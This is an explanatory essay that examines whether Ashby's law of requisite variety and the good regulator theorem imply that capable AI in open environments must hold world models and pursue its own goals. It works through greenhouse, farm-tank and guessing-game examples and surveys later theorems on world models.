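# Does coping with open environments force AI systems to become goal-directed?

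## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s. Two of its results still turn up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. Under this law, the number of responses a controller has limits the disturbances it can cancel. The second is the good regulator theorem, which Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970 in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Some writers on AI combine the two results to conclude that any AI that can cope with the open world must contain a model of that world and pursue goals in it. On that view, a very capable AI cannot be merely a tool.

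A greenhouse controller is an easy case. It keeps the air around the tomatoes near 21 °C using a thermometer, a heater and roof vents. Its rule is simple. It runs the heater below 20 °C, opens the vents above 22 °C, and otherwise leaves both alone. Sun, wind and an open door all change the temperature, but the controller doesn't have to tell them apart because it responds only to the thermometer reading.

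Now suppose the owner hands the whole farm to an AI system. Whitefly gets into the tomatoes. The power fails on the coldest night of January, and the spare generator can run only the heater or the pumps. Seedlings arrive nine days late. Then the owner phones to say that a buyer wants basil in place of a third of the tomatoes. No single reading captures all these problems, and fixing one can make another worse. Most people would say that the system needs to know about farms, and some would add that it must also have goals for this one.

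### The argument in five steps

The cybernetic argument turns those two hunches into a chain.

1. Open environments produce more kinds of disturbance than a designer can list.
2. A controller needs a matching variety of responses.
3. Choosing the right response requires a model of the environment.
4. A system that uses a model to hold an outcome against new obstacles is pursuing a goal.
5. So capable AI in open environments is goal-directed and cannot remain a tool.

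Here, a disturbance is an event outside the controller that would change the outcome if nothing counteracted it. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or events in a set, or the logarithm of that number.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on the two cybernetic results. Step 4 relies on a definition of "goal" rather than a theorem, and people use the word in several senses. Step 5 draws two conclusions in one sentence. Tool-like AI is AI, possibly very general, that informs people or carries out bounded requests while people choose the aims and the important actions. If the owner types "fill this week's orders" and the farm system works around a power cut, fills the orders and stops on Friday, it has both pursued a goal in some sense and behaved like a tool. To rule out such a system, the argument also needs the premise that coping with an open environment requires goals that the owner did not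 supply or cannot replace.

The conclusion could also apply to narrow AI, meaning AI built for a limited domain or set of tasks. If even one farm presents more problems than anyone can list, then working in a limited domain does not exempt a system from step 1.

### Who holds it

A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) came close to making the whole argument. The post repairs Conant and Ashby's theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The commenter concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended, real-world tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments", and will use them for something like expected utility maximisation. Maximising expected utility means choosing the action whose outcomes have the highest average value on some fixed scale.

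The commenter admitted to lacking the mathematics to check the proof, and invited pushback. As it stands, the comment arrives at goals by mistaking a premise of Wentworth's theorem for its conclusion. Wentworth assumes a regulator that already chooses optimally, in the expected-utility sense, on a given scale, and derives the model from that assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't show that having a model leads to maximising.

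Other writers argue for parts of the chain. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply Ashby's law to what they call foundation agents, which run a large language model in a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. They argue that to complete its tasks robustly, an agent needs at least as many distinguishable actions, and at least as many distinguishable internal states, as its environment has distinguishable states. A farm system that has fifty possible actions but can tell only three situations apart will often pick the wrong action. Wang and colleagues count the agent's world model as one source of this internal variety, which takes their argument as far as step 3.

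Their treatment of goals fits the rest of the chain less well. They warn that an agent on a long job tends to lose the goal its user gave it, as error messages and half-finished sub-tasks crowd out the original instruction. They recommend that designers repeat the instruction to the model at intervals and monitor for drift. This supports the idea that long jobs need a stable goal, but it counts against the idea that competent systems develop one on their own, since here designers have to keep supplying it.

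Many researchers defend step 3 without using Ashby's law. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), an agent must learn how the world changes and how its own actions affect what happens next in order to work across diverse environments. In *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) adapt Conant and Ashby's theorem to machines that learn, with a compressed representation of the whole system as the model. Their title uses "may", which is more cautious than the "must" in Conant and Ashby's 1970 version.

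Some opponents of ambitious AI accept much of this argument. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, defend a version of step 1. Their central notion is the affordance, an opportunity or obstacle on an agent's way to its goals, and their standard example is a use for an object. A bucket, for instance, can carry water, prop a door or keep frost off a seedling. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance. They also hold that a general AI would have to choose and refine its goals without human help, which is close to step 5. But they think that only organisms, not algorithms, can find new affordances, so they conclude that general AI is out of reach for computers as we know them.

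Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from physics. They argue that no mathematics we have can model an open environment, so AI will stay narrow. They even denied that machine learning could produce a machine able to hold a real conversation. That forecast has failed, and the agents that Wang and colleagues describe, which write software and prove theorems over thousands of reasoning steps, can do far more than converse. Landgrebe and Smith's account of what makes an environment open has held up better. So has a remark they take from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that a machine with the intelligence of an ant, and with goals that people could set, would already be very useful. Such a machine would cope with an open environment and take its goals from its owners, a combination that step 5 rules out.

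### Regulators, policies and regret

A regulator, or controller, is a system whose responses affect an outcome that something else is also disturbing. Four variables describe it. S is the state of its surroundings, X is what it observes, R is its response and Z is the outcome. In the greenhouse, S covers the weather and the open door, X is the thermometer reading, R is what the heater and vents do, and Z is the resulting temperature.

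The regulator's policy is its rule for turning observations into responses. Wentworth writes it as P[R|X], the probability of each response given each observation. The greenhouse controller runs the heater with probability 1 when the reading is 18 °C. A broken controller that switched the heater on and off at random would also have a policy, under which the heater runs with probability one half whatever the reading. For more flexible systems, a policy also needs a goal as input. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and outputs an action. Under this definition, the owner's phone call about the basil changes the goal but not the policy.

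Two regulators can have the same policy but entirely different internal workings. One might look up each reading in a printed table, while the other simulates the air in the greenhouse minute by minute and picks the response that works best in the simulation. If they always respond alike, an observer who sees only the readings and responses cannot tell which is which. Much of the dispute over step 3 is about whether facts about a policy can ever establish what the system contains.

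Regret is how far a system falls short of the best achievable performance, so failures that no system could have avoided don't count towards it. Suppose the best possible management could fill the farm's order in 80 weeks out of 100, because blight and late lorries make it impossible in the other 20, and the AI system fills it in 72. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define regret as a difference in expected utility, so if a filled order counts as 1, the regret is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. Richens, Abel and colleagues instead use a ratio, which gives a failure rate of 0.1, since 72 is nine tenths of 80.

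A regret bound is a guarantee that the shortfall never exceeds a given figure across a set of tasks or conditions. Both papers start from such a bound and derive something the agent must have learned. Results of this form ("any system that performs this well must have this structure") are called selection theorems.

In these papers, the agent must have learned a world model, which is information that can be used to predict how the environment will change under different actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues define a world model as any approximation, with a known limit on its error, of the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. One entry in such a model might be "If the air is at 15 °C and the heater runs for an hour, it will reach 20 °C nine times in ten." Even an accurate record of the current temperature would not count as an entry, because it doesn't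 describe the effect of any action.

### Entropy and mutual information

The cybernetic results need a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is Shannon entropy, after the mathematician Claude Shannon. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pin down the face (is it above four, and so on by halves). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has none. When all the possibilities are equally likely, entropy equals variety in its logarithmic form. When some are likelier than others, entropy is lower.

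Conant and Ashby score a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, with lower entropy being better. If the greenhouse is always at 21 °C, the entropy of the temperature is zero and the regulator is perfect by this measure. It would also be perfect at a constant 45 °C, even though that would kill the tomato plants. Entropy measures only how steady the outcome is, so a low score alone does not show that a system is pursuing a goal its owner would recognise.

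Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend rolls the eight-sided die out of sight and reports only that the result is even. Four faces remain possible, so 2 of the original 3 bits of uncertainty are left, and the report carried 1 bit. Similarly, suppose the farm has eight equally likely kinds of weather, four warm and four cold, and the greenhouse has a sensor that shows only "warm" or "cold". The reading shares 1 bit with the weather. If a controller responds only to this reading, its responses can share at most 1 bit with the weather, however many settings its heater has.

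Mutual information is too weak a test for whether a system has a model, because a system's internal state can share many bits with its surroundings without modelling them. A thermometer in the yard shares information with the weather, but nobody could work out from it what would happen if the vents opened.

### Four meanings of "open"

An open environment is one whose disturbances or tasks cannot all be listed when the system is built. This definition covers at least four situations, and the theorems behind steps 2 and 3 apply to different ones. The argument holds only if "open" means the same thing in every step.

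The mildest situation is a large number of *known disturbances*. The greenhouse faces every combination of sun, wind, rain and open doors, perhaps thousands, too many to write down but all of familiar kinds. Ashby's law applies to this situation because it compares the variety of the responses with the variety of the disturbances, which requires the set of disturbances to have a definite size, even if nobody has counted it.

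*Novel disturbances* are ones that the system has never met. Richens and Everitt prove a theorem about agents that keep their regret low when outside interventions change the environment. These interventions act on a fixed set of variables, for example by forcing a variable to a value, shifting it or adding noise to it. The theorem therefore covers new values of known variables, such as a night fifteen degrees colder than any on record, but not new variables, such as whitefly on a farm whose description had no place for insects. Richens and Everitt themselves list a change in the set of variables among the shifts that their method does not naturally represent.

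The other kind of openness is *many tasks* in one environment, such as tomatoes this week and basil the next. Wentworth's theorem is of this type. His regulator receives some information early and learns only later which "game" it has to play, so it must keep whatever any of the possible games could make relevant. Richens, Abel and colleagues also vary the task and keep the environment fixed. Their environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with the 2024 one to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new tasks. An agent can be optimal at every task in a fixed environment without knowing which of two linked variables causes the other, but that ignorance can make it fail when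 the environment changes.

Landgrebe and Smith have in mind the hardest situation, *changing rules*. They reserve the word "agent" for an artefact that acts in an open environment on the basis of what it senses. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, but an assembly-line robot and a driverless airport train on its own closed track are not. An engineer can write down the variables in the robot's surroundings once, because the list is fixed. In city traffic, they argue, the list keeps changing, as when birds fly low across the road at the moment a child runs out after a ball. On the farm, a new law might ban the spray, or a pest might become resistant to it.

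None of the theorems above applies to such an environment, because each takes the variables or the rules as fixed. Richens and colleagues write that when nobody can feasibly learn how an environment works, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. They add that it will have to do some of its learning while it acts, no faster than the environment responds to what it tries.

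## How many responses a controller needs: the law of requisite variety

Step 2 of the cybernetic argument, on matching disturbances with responses, rests on the law of requisite variety. Ashby derived the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) from a two-player game played on a small table of outcomes.

### The game between disturbance and regulator

One player, D, stands for the disturbance, and the other, R, for the regulator. Both can see the table. D picks a row, then R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

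| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If the target is *a*, R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Other sets of answers would let R force *b* or *c* every time.

Some tables make R's job too easy. If a column held only *a*, R could choose it every time without looking at D's move. Ashby excludes such tables by requiring that no outcome appear twice in the same column. So if R never changes its response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes.

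We can draw up a table of this kind for the greenhouse heater. Suppose there are nine kinds of night, which would leave the unheated air at temperatures from 12 to 20 °C, and the heater has three settings, which add 0, 3 or 6 degrees.

| Without heating | Add 0 | Add 3 | Add 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 12 | 15 | **18** |
| 13 °C | 13 | 16 | **19** |
| 14 °C | 14 | 17 | **20** |
| 15 °C | 15 | **18** | 21 |
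| 16 °C | 16 | **19** | 22 |
| 17 °C | 17 | **20** | 23 |
| 18 °C | **18** | 21 | 24 |
| 19 °C | **19** | 22 | 25 |
| 20 °C | **20** | 23 | 26 |

Each column has nine different temperatures, so the condition holds. Ashby's proof works through such a table one row at a time. To repeat an outcome in a second row, R must switch to a new column, because no column contains that outcome twice. To repeat it in a third row, R must switch again, and by then it has used all three columns. So each outcome can cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least three outcomes. In general,

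$$|Z| \ge \frac{|D|}{|R|}$$

where the bars stand for the number of different outcomes, disturbances and responses. To hold the greenhouse at a single temperature on all nine kinds of night, the heater would need nine settings. With variety measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, and the minimum variety of the outcome is the variety of D minus the variety of R. Ashby's summary was that "variety can destroy variety".

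The bold cells reach the minimum, with temperatures of 18, 19 and 20 °C. Some tables that meet the same condition don't allow that. In a nine-by-three table of letters from Ashby, for example, R can't get fewer than five different outcomes. The count also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. A heater whose settings added 0, 1 or 2 degrees could limit the temperatures to three as well, but they would be 14, 17 and 20 °C, which would be worse for the tomatoes.

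The proof doesn't specify a target, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows that someone other than the regulator can choose one. Ashby adds a third party, C, who names the outcome while the regulator, R, deals with the disturbances. If R regulates perfectly, whatever outcome C names will happen, so C has complete control. An owner who wants to switch from tomatoes to basil therefore needs a system that regulates well, but the law doesn't imply that the system prefers either crop.

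### From counting to entropy

Counting treats a once-in-a-century frost like an ordinary cool night. Ashby also proved the law for entropies, which take account of how often each disturbance occurs. The condition on columns becomes H(Z|R) ≥ H(D|R): for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

$$H(D) + H(R \mid D) = H(R) + H(D \mid R) \le H(R) + H(Z \mid R) \le H(R) + H(Z)$$

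The two sides of the equality are two ways of writing the joint uncertainty of D and R. The first inequality is the condition, and the second holds because knowing R can't make Z more uncertain on average. Rearranging gives

$$H(Z) \ge H(D) - \left[\,H(R) - H(R \mid D)\,\right]$$

If the disturbance fully determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the bound is H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R). When the nine kinds of night are equally likely, H(D) is about 3.17 bits. The controller in the table uses each setting on three of the nine, so H(R) is about 1.58 bits. H(Z) is therefore at least 1.58 bits, the entropy of three equally likely temperatures.

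The quantity in square brackets is the mutual information between the response and the disturbance, so a response helps only to the extent that it tracks the disturbance. A heater that switched between its three settings at random would have just as much variety, but its mutual information with the weather would be zero, and it would cancel none of the weather's effect. In Ashby's terms, a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He applied this limit to dictators, whose personal power to regulate a country is limited to that of one man, and it applies equally to a person overseeing many AI systems.

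One of Ashby's exercises works backward from a controller's capacity to the disturbances it faces. A ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Since ships normally manage with these controls, Ashby asks the reader to infer an upper limit on the variety per second in the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten them. The sea has far more than 6.3 bits of detail per second, but very little of that detail requires a different order from the bridge.

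### Ways round the bound

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a theorem about how a table can be arranged, so no new machine could disprove it. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, criticized the law as "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers miss other ways to build a controller. The criticism doesn't affect the proof, but the warning is fair, because the law applies to a real controller only if the controller's surroundings meet the condition on the table's columns, and often they don't.

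Passive buffering is one reason. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to nothing much, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. The shell doesn't need to distinguish one bite from another. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the same proof gives

$$|Z| \ge \frac{|D|}{k\,|R|}$$

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later reference entry, subtracts a constant K from the logarithmic bound to account for buffering. Suppose thick insulation merged the nine kinds of night into three groups of three, so that all the nights in a group produced the same indoor temperature. A heater with three suitable settings could then hold the greenhouse at one temperature.

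Tolerance has a similar effect, even without insulation. If tomatoes grow equally well anywhere between 18 and 20 °C, the three temperatures in bold count as one outcome, "warm enough", and the original three settings achieve it every night.

A designer can also reduce the number of disturbances the system faces. Another of Ashby's tables has five disturbances and four responses, and R has to watch D's moves to get *a* every time. If D never plays the fifth move, R can get *a* by always playing γ. Similarly, if netting keeps whitefly out of the greenhouse, the farm system needs no response to whitefly.

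These exceptions matter for step 1 of the argument. If an open environment produced an unlimited number of disturbances that each needed its own response, no finite controller could cope with it, whether or not it had a model or goals. Farmers do cope, so most differences between one day and the next must be irrelevant to what they are trying to hold steady. Wang and colleagues' version of the law, in which an agent needs as many actions as its environment has distinguishable states, is therefore too strong. An agent needs only as many actions as there are situations that call for different ones, though in a large environment that can still be a great many. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), Ashby argued that complex systems involve such large flows of information that the limit is likely to dominate the choice of strategy.

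### How much a controller must observe

Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved a related bound that doesn't need the condition on columns. They compare controllers that have no information about the system's state with controllers that have some. *Proof Explained*, a later guide to the theorem, calls their policies blind and sighted, respectively.

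Earplugs muffle whatever sound arrives and carry no information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted copy to cancel it, so their output depends closely on what they pick up. They can remove sound that gets past earplugs, but only if their microphones work.

Let S be the state of the surroundings before the controller responds and S′ the state afterwards. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(S) − H(S′), and the theorem is

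$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(S;R)$$

The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, and the second is the mutual information between the state and the response. A controller therefore needs at least one bit of information about the state for each bit of reduction beyond the blind maximum.

The proof starts with a single response *r*. Whenever a sighted controller gives *r*, it behaves exactly like a blind controller that always gives *r*, except that the states follow the distribution of S given *r* instead of the original one. The blind maximum is taken over every starting distribution, so it also limits the entropy reduction for this one. Averaging over all the responses gives H(S|R) − H(S′|R) ≤ ΔH_blind^max. Since H(S′) is at least H(S′|R), the total reduction H(S) − H(S′) can't exceed the blind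 maximum plus the mutual information H(S) − H(S|R).

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a single random bit that a controller can either leave alone or flip. A controller that acts without reading the bit cannot reduce its entropy. One that reads the bit correctly and flips every 1 makes the result always 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the reading carries only about 0.53 bits and entropy falls by the same amount, so both cases meet the bound exactly.

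It can also be very loose, as a guessing game shows. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a guess. The computer outputs 00000 if the guess is right and the string it picked if the guess is wrong. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible, and may see some of the computer's bits before guessing.

A blind player should always guess the same string, say 11111. The output is then 00000 in two of the 32 cases, when the computer picks 11111 and when it picks 00000. This lowers the entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, which makes the output 00000 in three cases. Each further bit the player sees doubles the number of strings they can guess correctly.

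| Bits seen | Chance that the output is 00000 | Entropy left (bits) | Information the theorem can prove (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 32/32 | 0 | 4 |

The last column is the reduction in entropy minus the blind maximum, or zero if that is negative. The blind maximum here is 1 bit, compared with the 0.06 bits that a blind player gains in the actual game. It comes from a different starting distribution, in which the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal chances. A player who always guesses 11111 then gets 00000 every time and removes 1 bit of entropy without seeing anything. So an observer who knew only that a player had reduced the entropy to 2.83 bits could prove that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually had 4.

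*Proof Explained* shows that the inequality would be tidier but false if it compared each policy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution. Suppose a wrong guess in the game produces one of the other 31 strings at random, and the computer picks from only four strings. A player who sees which string the computer picked has 2 bits of information and removes all 2 bits of entropy. The best blind player guesses right a quarter of the time and raises the entropy to about 4.5 bits, a reduction of about −2.5 bits. The tidier inequality would then require 2 ≤ −2.5 + 2, which is false.

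When the blind term is large, the theorem may not show that a successful controller has observed anything. The same guide gives the example of an environment in which one action sends every state to the same place, so a blind policy can remove all the entropy by taking that action. Similarly, the farm system could shut off the water and let every field die back to bare soil. Measured by entropy, that would be a success, like the greenhouse held at 45 °C. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), Delvenne and Sandberg suggested in 2013 how to extend the theorem to more general cost functions, which would let a dead field count as a failure.

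### Why variety does not require a model

Ashby's law and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem both support a modest version of step 3. When the environment doesn't stabilize on its own, a successful controller's responses must carry information about that environment. But neither result shows that the controller needs a world model.

The nine-row heater table can be reduced to a card that gives only the setting for each kind of night. The card would read "12, 13 or 14 degrees: add 6", "15, 16 or 17: add 3" and "18, 19 or 20: add 0". A controller that follows it has all the variety the law requires and does as well as any three-setting heater can. The card doesn't show what temperature a setting will produce, or what would happen with a different one. The controller needs only the card, whether its writer worked out the full table first or tried settings until something worked.

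Even so, a good card reveals something about the world, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measured how much in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. They considered environments with *n* states and *m* actions, and assumed that every possible set of rules for moving between states was equally likely. An observer who sees a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward then learns exactly *n* log *m* bits about the environment. Writing the policy as a lookup table takes the same number of bits, since each of the *n* rows names one of *m* actions. With nine states and three actions, that is about 14 bits. A full model would need far more, because it would have to give the probability of reaching each of the nine states for each of the 27 combinations of state and action.

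Having information also doesn't mean using it well. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, show that successful regulation needs information when challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and can't reach the output by some other route. But they also construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. A greenhouse controller with its wires crossed, so that it heats on warm nights and not on cold ones, shares just as much information with the weather as a working one. The two differ in how well their responses fit the way the greenhouse behaves. *Proof Explained* lists, as a problem for future work, a theorem about whether a policy models those dynamics and not just the current state.

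### The compression reply

A defender of step 3 can reply that lookup tables work only in toy examples. Suppose the farm system has 20 sensors that each report yes or no on a condition, such as whether the soil is dry, a door is open or a pump is running. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of readings, and a lookup table needs a row for each.

Such a table is easy to store but much harder to fill in. With 16 possible responses, each row takes 4 bits, and the whole table fits in half a megabyte. But if the system met a new combination every minute and found the right response at the first attempt, it would need about two years to complete the table. With 30 sensors, the table would have more than a billion rows and take about 2,000 years to complete. If the right response depended on the last three readings of the original 20 sensors, there would be 2⁶⁰ rows, more than a billion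 billion.

The system would have to respond to new combinations of readings long before it had completed the table. After 100,000 different combinations, it would have filled in less than a tenth of the rows, and those rows don't show how to respond to the rest. A short rule such as "run the heater if at least three of the five greenhouse thermometers read cold" determines what the heater should do in all 1,048,576 cases, including those that have never come up, because it ignores the other 15 sensors. A system with limited experience to learn from, or limited memory, is therefore under pressure to replace the table with something shorter.

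This is a good reply, but it relies on premises that aren't in Ashby's law. The law limits what a regulator with a given set of responses can achieve, regardless of how the regulator got its policy. In the chapters that derive the law, Ashby assumes the regulator already exists, whether inborn or manufactured, and leaves the question of what made it for later. A table of a million rows and a one-line rule that always gives the same responses have the same variety. To prefer the rule, the defender needs a premise about the resources needed to learn and store a policy.

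The reply also works only if the environment is regular. There are 16 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to fill in the farm system's table, or 2 to the power of 4,194,304. There are fewer than 2 to the power of 1,000,000 descriptions shorter than a million bits. So hardly any of the possible tables could be compressed to even a quarter of their size, and for the rest a controller would have to learn nearly every row separately. Compression works on a farm because the farm's table is far from random. Similar weather usually requires similar heating, and the right heater setting rarely depends on the pump.

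These premises are reasonable for an AI system that learns from examples. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to string together 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so a language model can't have a stored answer for every request. What it learns has to cover cases that were not in its training data.

This still doesn't show that the system needs a world model, because it only needs to compress its policy. The thermometer rule reduces a million-row table to one sentence without any prediction. To reach step 3, the defender has to show that in open environments, the most efficient way to produce the right responses is to predict what each one would lead to. Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof was meant to show more directly that the regulator must itself be a model.

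## What the good regulator theorem proves

By 1970, engineers and scientists were building models of many systems they hoped to control. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, mention the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. People expected these models to help, but a sponsor could always object that another method would work as well. Conant and Ashby wanted to settle the matter with a proof, and they wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". In their view, designers could start by building a model without worrying that the work would be useless, and neuroscientists could stop asking whether the brain models its environment, because the theorem showed that it must.

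Many readers accepted their claim. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, reports more than 1,700 citations. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, found the theorem used in psychology, neuroscience and robotics. One example is a paper of advice for new robotics students, which cites the theorem to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the use of the theorem to argue for machine consciousness, but accepts that regulation requires internal models and holds that a thermostat contains one.

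The theorem proves much less than this.

### The setup

The proof uses three quantities: the state of the system, S, the regulator's response, R, and the outcome, Z. A fixed rule, ψ, gives the outcome for each combination of state and response. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator follows a policy, p(R|S), which can choose between responses at random. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as the system allows.

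Suppose the farm has a water tank with an overflow pipe that drains anything above 300 litres. Each morning the tank holds 100, 200 or 300 litres, with equal probability, and a controller can add 0, 100 or 200 litres from the well. The table shows how much the tank holds afterwards.

| Level in the morning | Add 0 | Add 100 | Add 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 litres | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 200 litres | 200 | 300 | 300 |
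| 300 litres | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A controller that fills the tank every morning makes the entropy of the outcome zero, which is the lowest possible.

### The proof

Suppose a controller always leaves the tank at 300 litres when it starts at 200 or 300, but tosses a coin between adding 100 and adding 200 when it starts at 100. The tank ends up with 300 litres on five mornings out of six and 200 litres on the other, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Since 300 litres is already the likelier outcome, the controller can lower the entropy by producing it more often. Always adding 200 litres when the tank starts at 100 reduces the entropy to zero, while always adding 100 raises it to about 0.92 bits.

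The same reasoning works for any system. Suppose one state sometimes leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂, and that their overall probabilities are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ at least as large as p₂. If the regulator shifts a small probability Δ from z₂ to z₁, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\Delta} = \log_2 \frac{p_2 - \Delta}{p_1 + \Delta}$$

The fraction is less than 1, so the rate is negative and the entropy falls. A regulator that lets one state lead to two outcomes can therefore always do better. Under an optimal regulator, each state leads to exactly one outcome, which makes Z a function of S.

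This still allows some randomness. When the tank starts at 200 litres, adding 100 and adding 200 both fill it, so a controller could choose between them at random without affecting the outcome. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". They simplify it by picking one of the responses it uses in each state and having it always give that response in that state. The entropy of the outcome stays the same, and R is now a function of S.

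The good regulator theorem proves only that the simplest regulators that minimise the entropy of the outcome give one definite response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are those states "seen through a mapping".

Conant and Ashby assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, to shorten their proof. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) gives a proof that doesn't need this assumption.

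### A controller that ignores the tank

Six controllers for the tank meet the theorem's conditions. At 100 litres, only adding 200 fills the tank. At 200 litres, two responses fill it, and at 300 litres all three do, so there are 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.

One of the six controllers adds exactly the 200, 100 or 0 litres that are missing. Anyone who knew how much it had added could work out the morning's level, so its response shares about 1.58 bits with the state, which is all the information in the state. Another adds 200 litres every morning. It doesn't need a gauge, and its response shares no information with the state. But it always fills the tank without randomising, and a constant response is still a function of S. Under the theorem, it is therefore as much a model of the tank as the controller that measures the level.

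Thobani gives a similar example from golf, in which the ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees plays optimally, but a putter fixed at that angle isn't a model of where the hole is. Harwood also thinks it makes no sense to call a constant regulator a model.

Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, then a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, then a subway map that shows only the connections correctly, and found no natural point at which things stop being models. They acknowledged that it might seem possible to prove "practically any assertion one likes", including the claim in their own title, by adjusting the definitions.

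The definition they chose compares the regulator and the system as two boxes that receive the same input, such as the weather. If the input is *i*, the system produces σ(i) and the regulator produces ρ(i). The regulator is a model if some mapping *h* turns one into the other for every input:

$$\rho(i) = h[\sigma(i)]$$

A constant *h* also satisfies this condition, though it may sound more demanding than "R is a function of S". The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which would normally mean that *h* gives every state its own response. Only one of the six tank controllers does that.

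A defender could reply that the tank is unusual because its overflow pipe lets one response produce the same outcome in several states. Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column of the table, but the tank's last column contains 300 three times. Where the condition holds, a regulator that keeps the outcome constant needs a different response for each state, so the state can be inferred exactly from the response. Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't include this condition, but adding it would justify the stronger wording for many systems.

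Even with that addition, the regulator would need only a code for the current state, not a world model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth shows how easily a regulator can meet the definition of a model. One that simply copies its input S to its output counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is.

### A regulator that sees everything

Conant and Ashby's proof works with p(R|S), so it lets the regulator respond to the exact state of the system. Wentworth points out that they started with a different problem, in which the regulator has to act on whatever input it has. The difference matters on a farm, where the regulator may not detect whitefly eggs on the undersides of leaves or a pump that is about to fail. The setup also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which reads the outcome it is controlling, although Conant and Ashby thought their theorem covered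 this kind of feedback.

Later work has largely solved the problem of regulators that observe the system imperfectly. If the regulator's observations, X, are enough to work out the system's state, S, the original proof still holds. If they aren't, Wentworth showed that when a regulator maximises expected utility and doesn't vary its responses needlessly, those responses depend only on P[S|X], the probabilities of the different states given what it has observed. Suppose the tank's gauge shows the level in green on weekdays and in red at weekends, and the day makes no difference to the level. The colour doesn't change the probabilities, so the controller should respond to a red "200" the same way as to a green one.

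Wentworth wasn't sure whether the same was true for minimum entropy, because the response that minimizes entropy in one situation can depend on the responses in others. For example, a greenhouse that is always at 15 °C on still nights and always at 25 °C on windy ones has zero entropy on each kind of night, but 1 bit overall if the two kinds are equally common.

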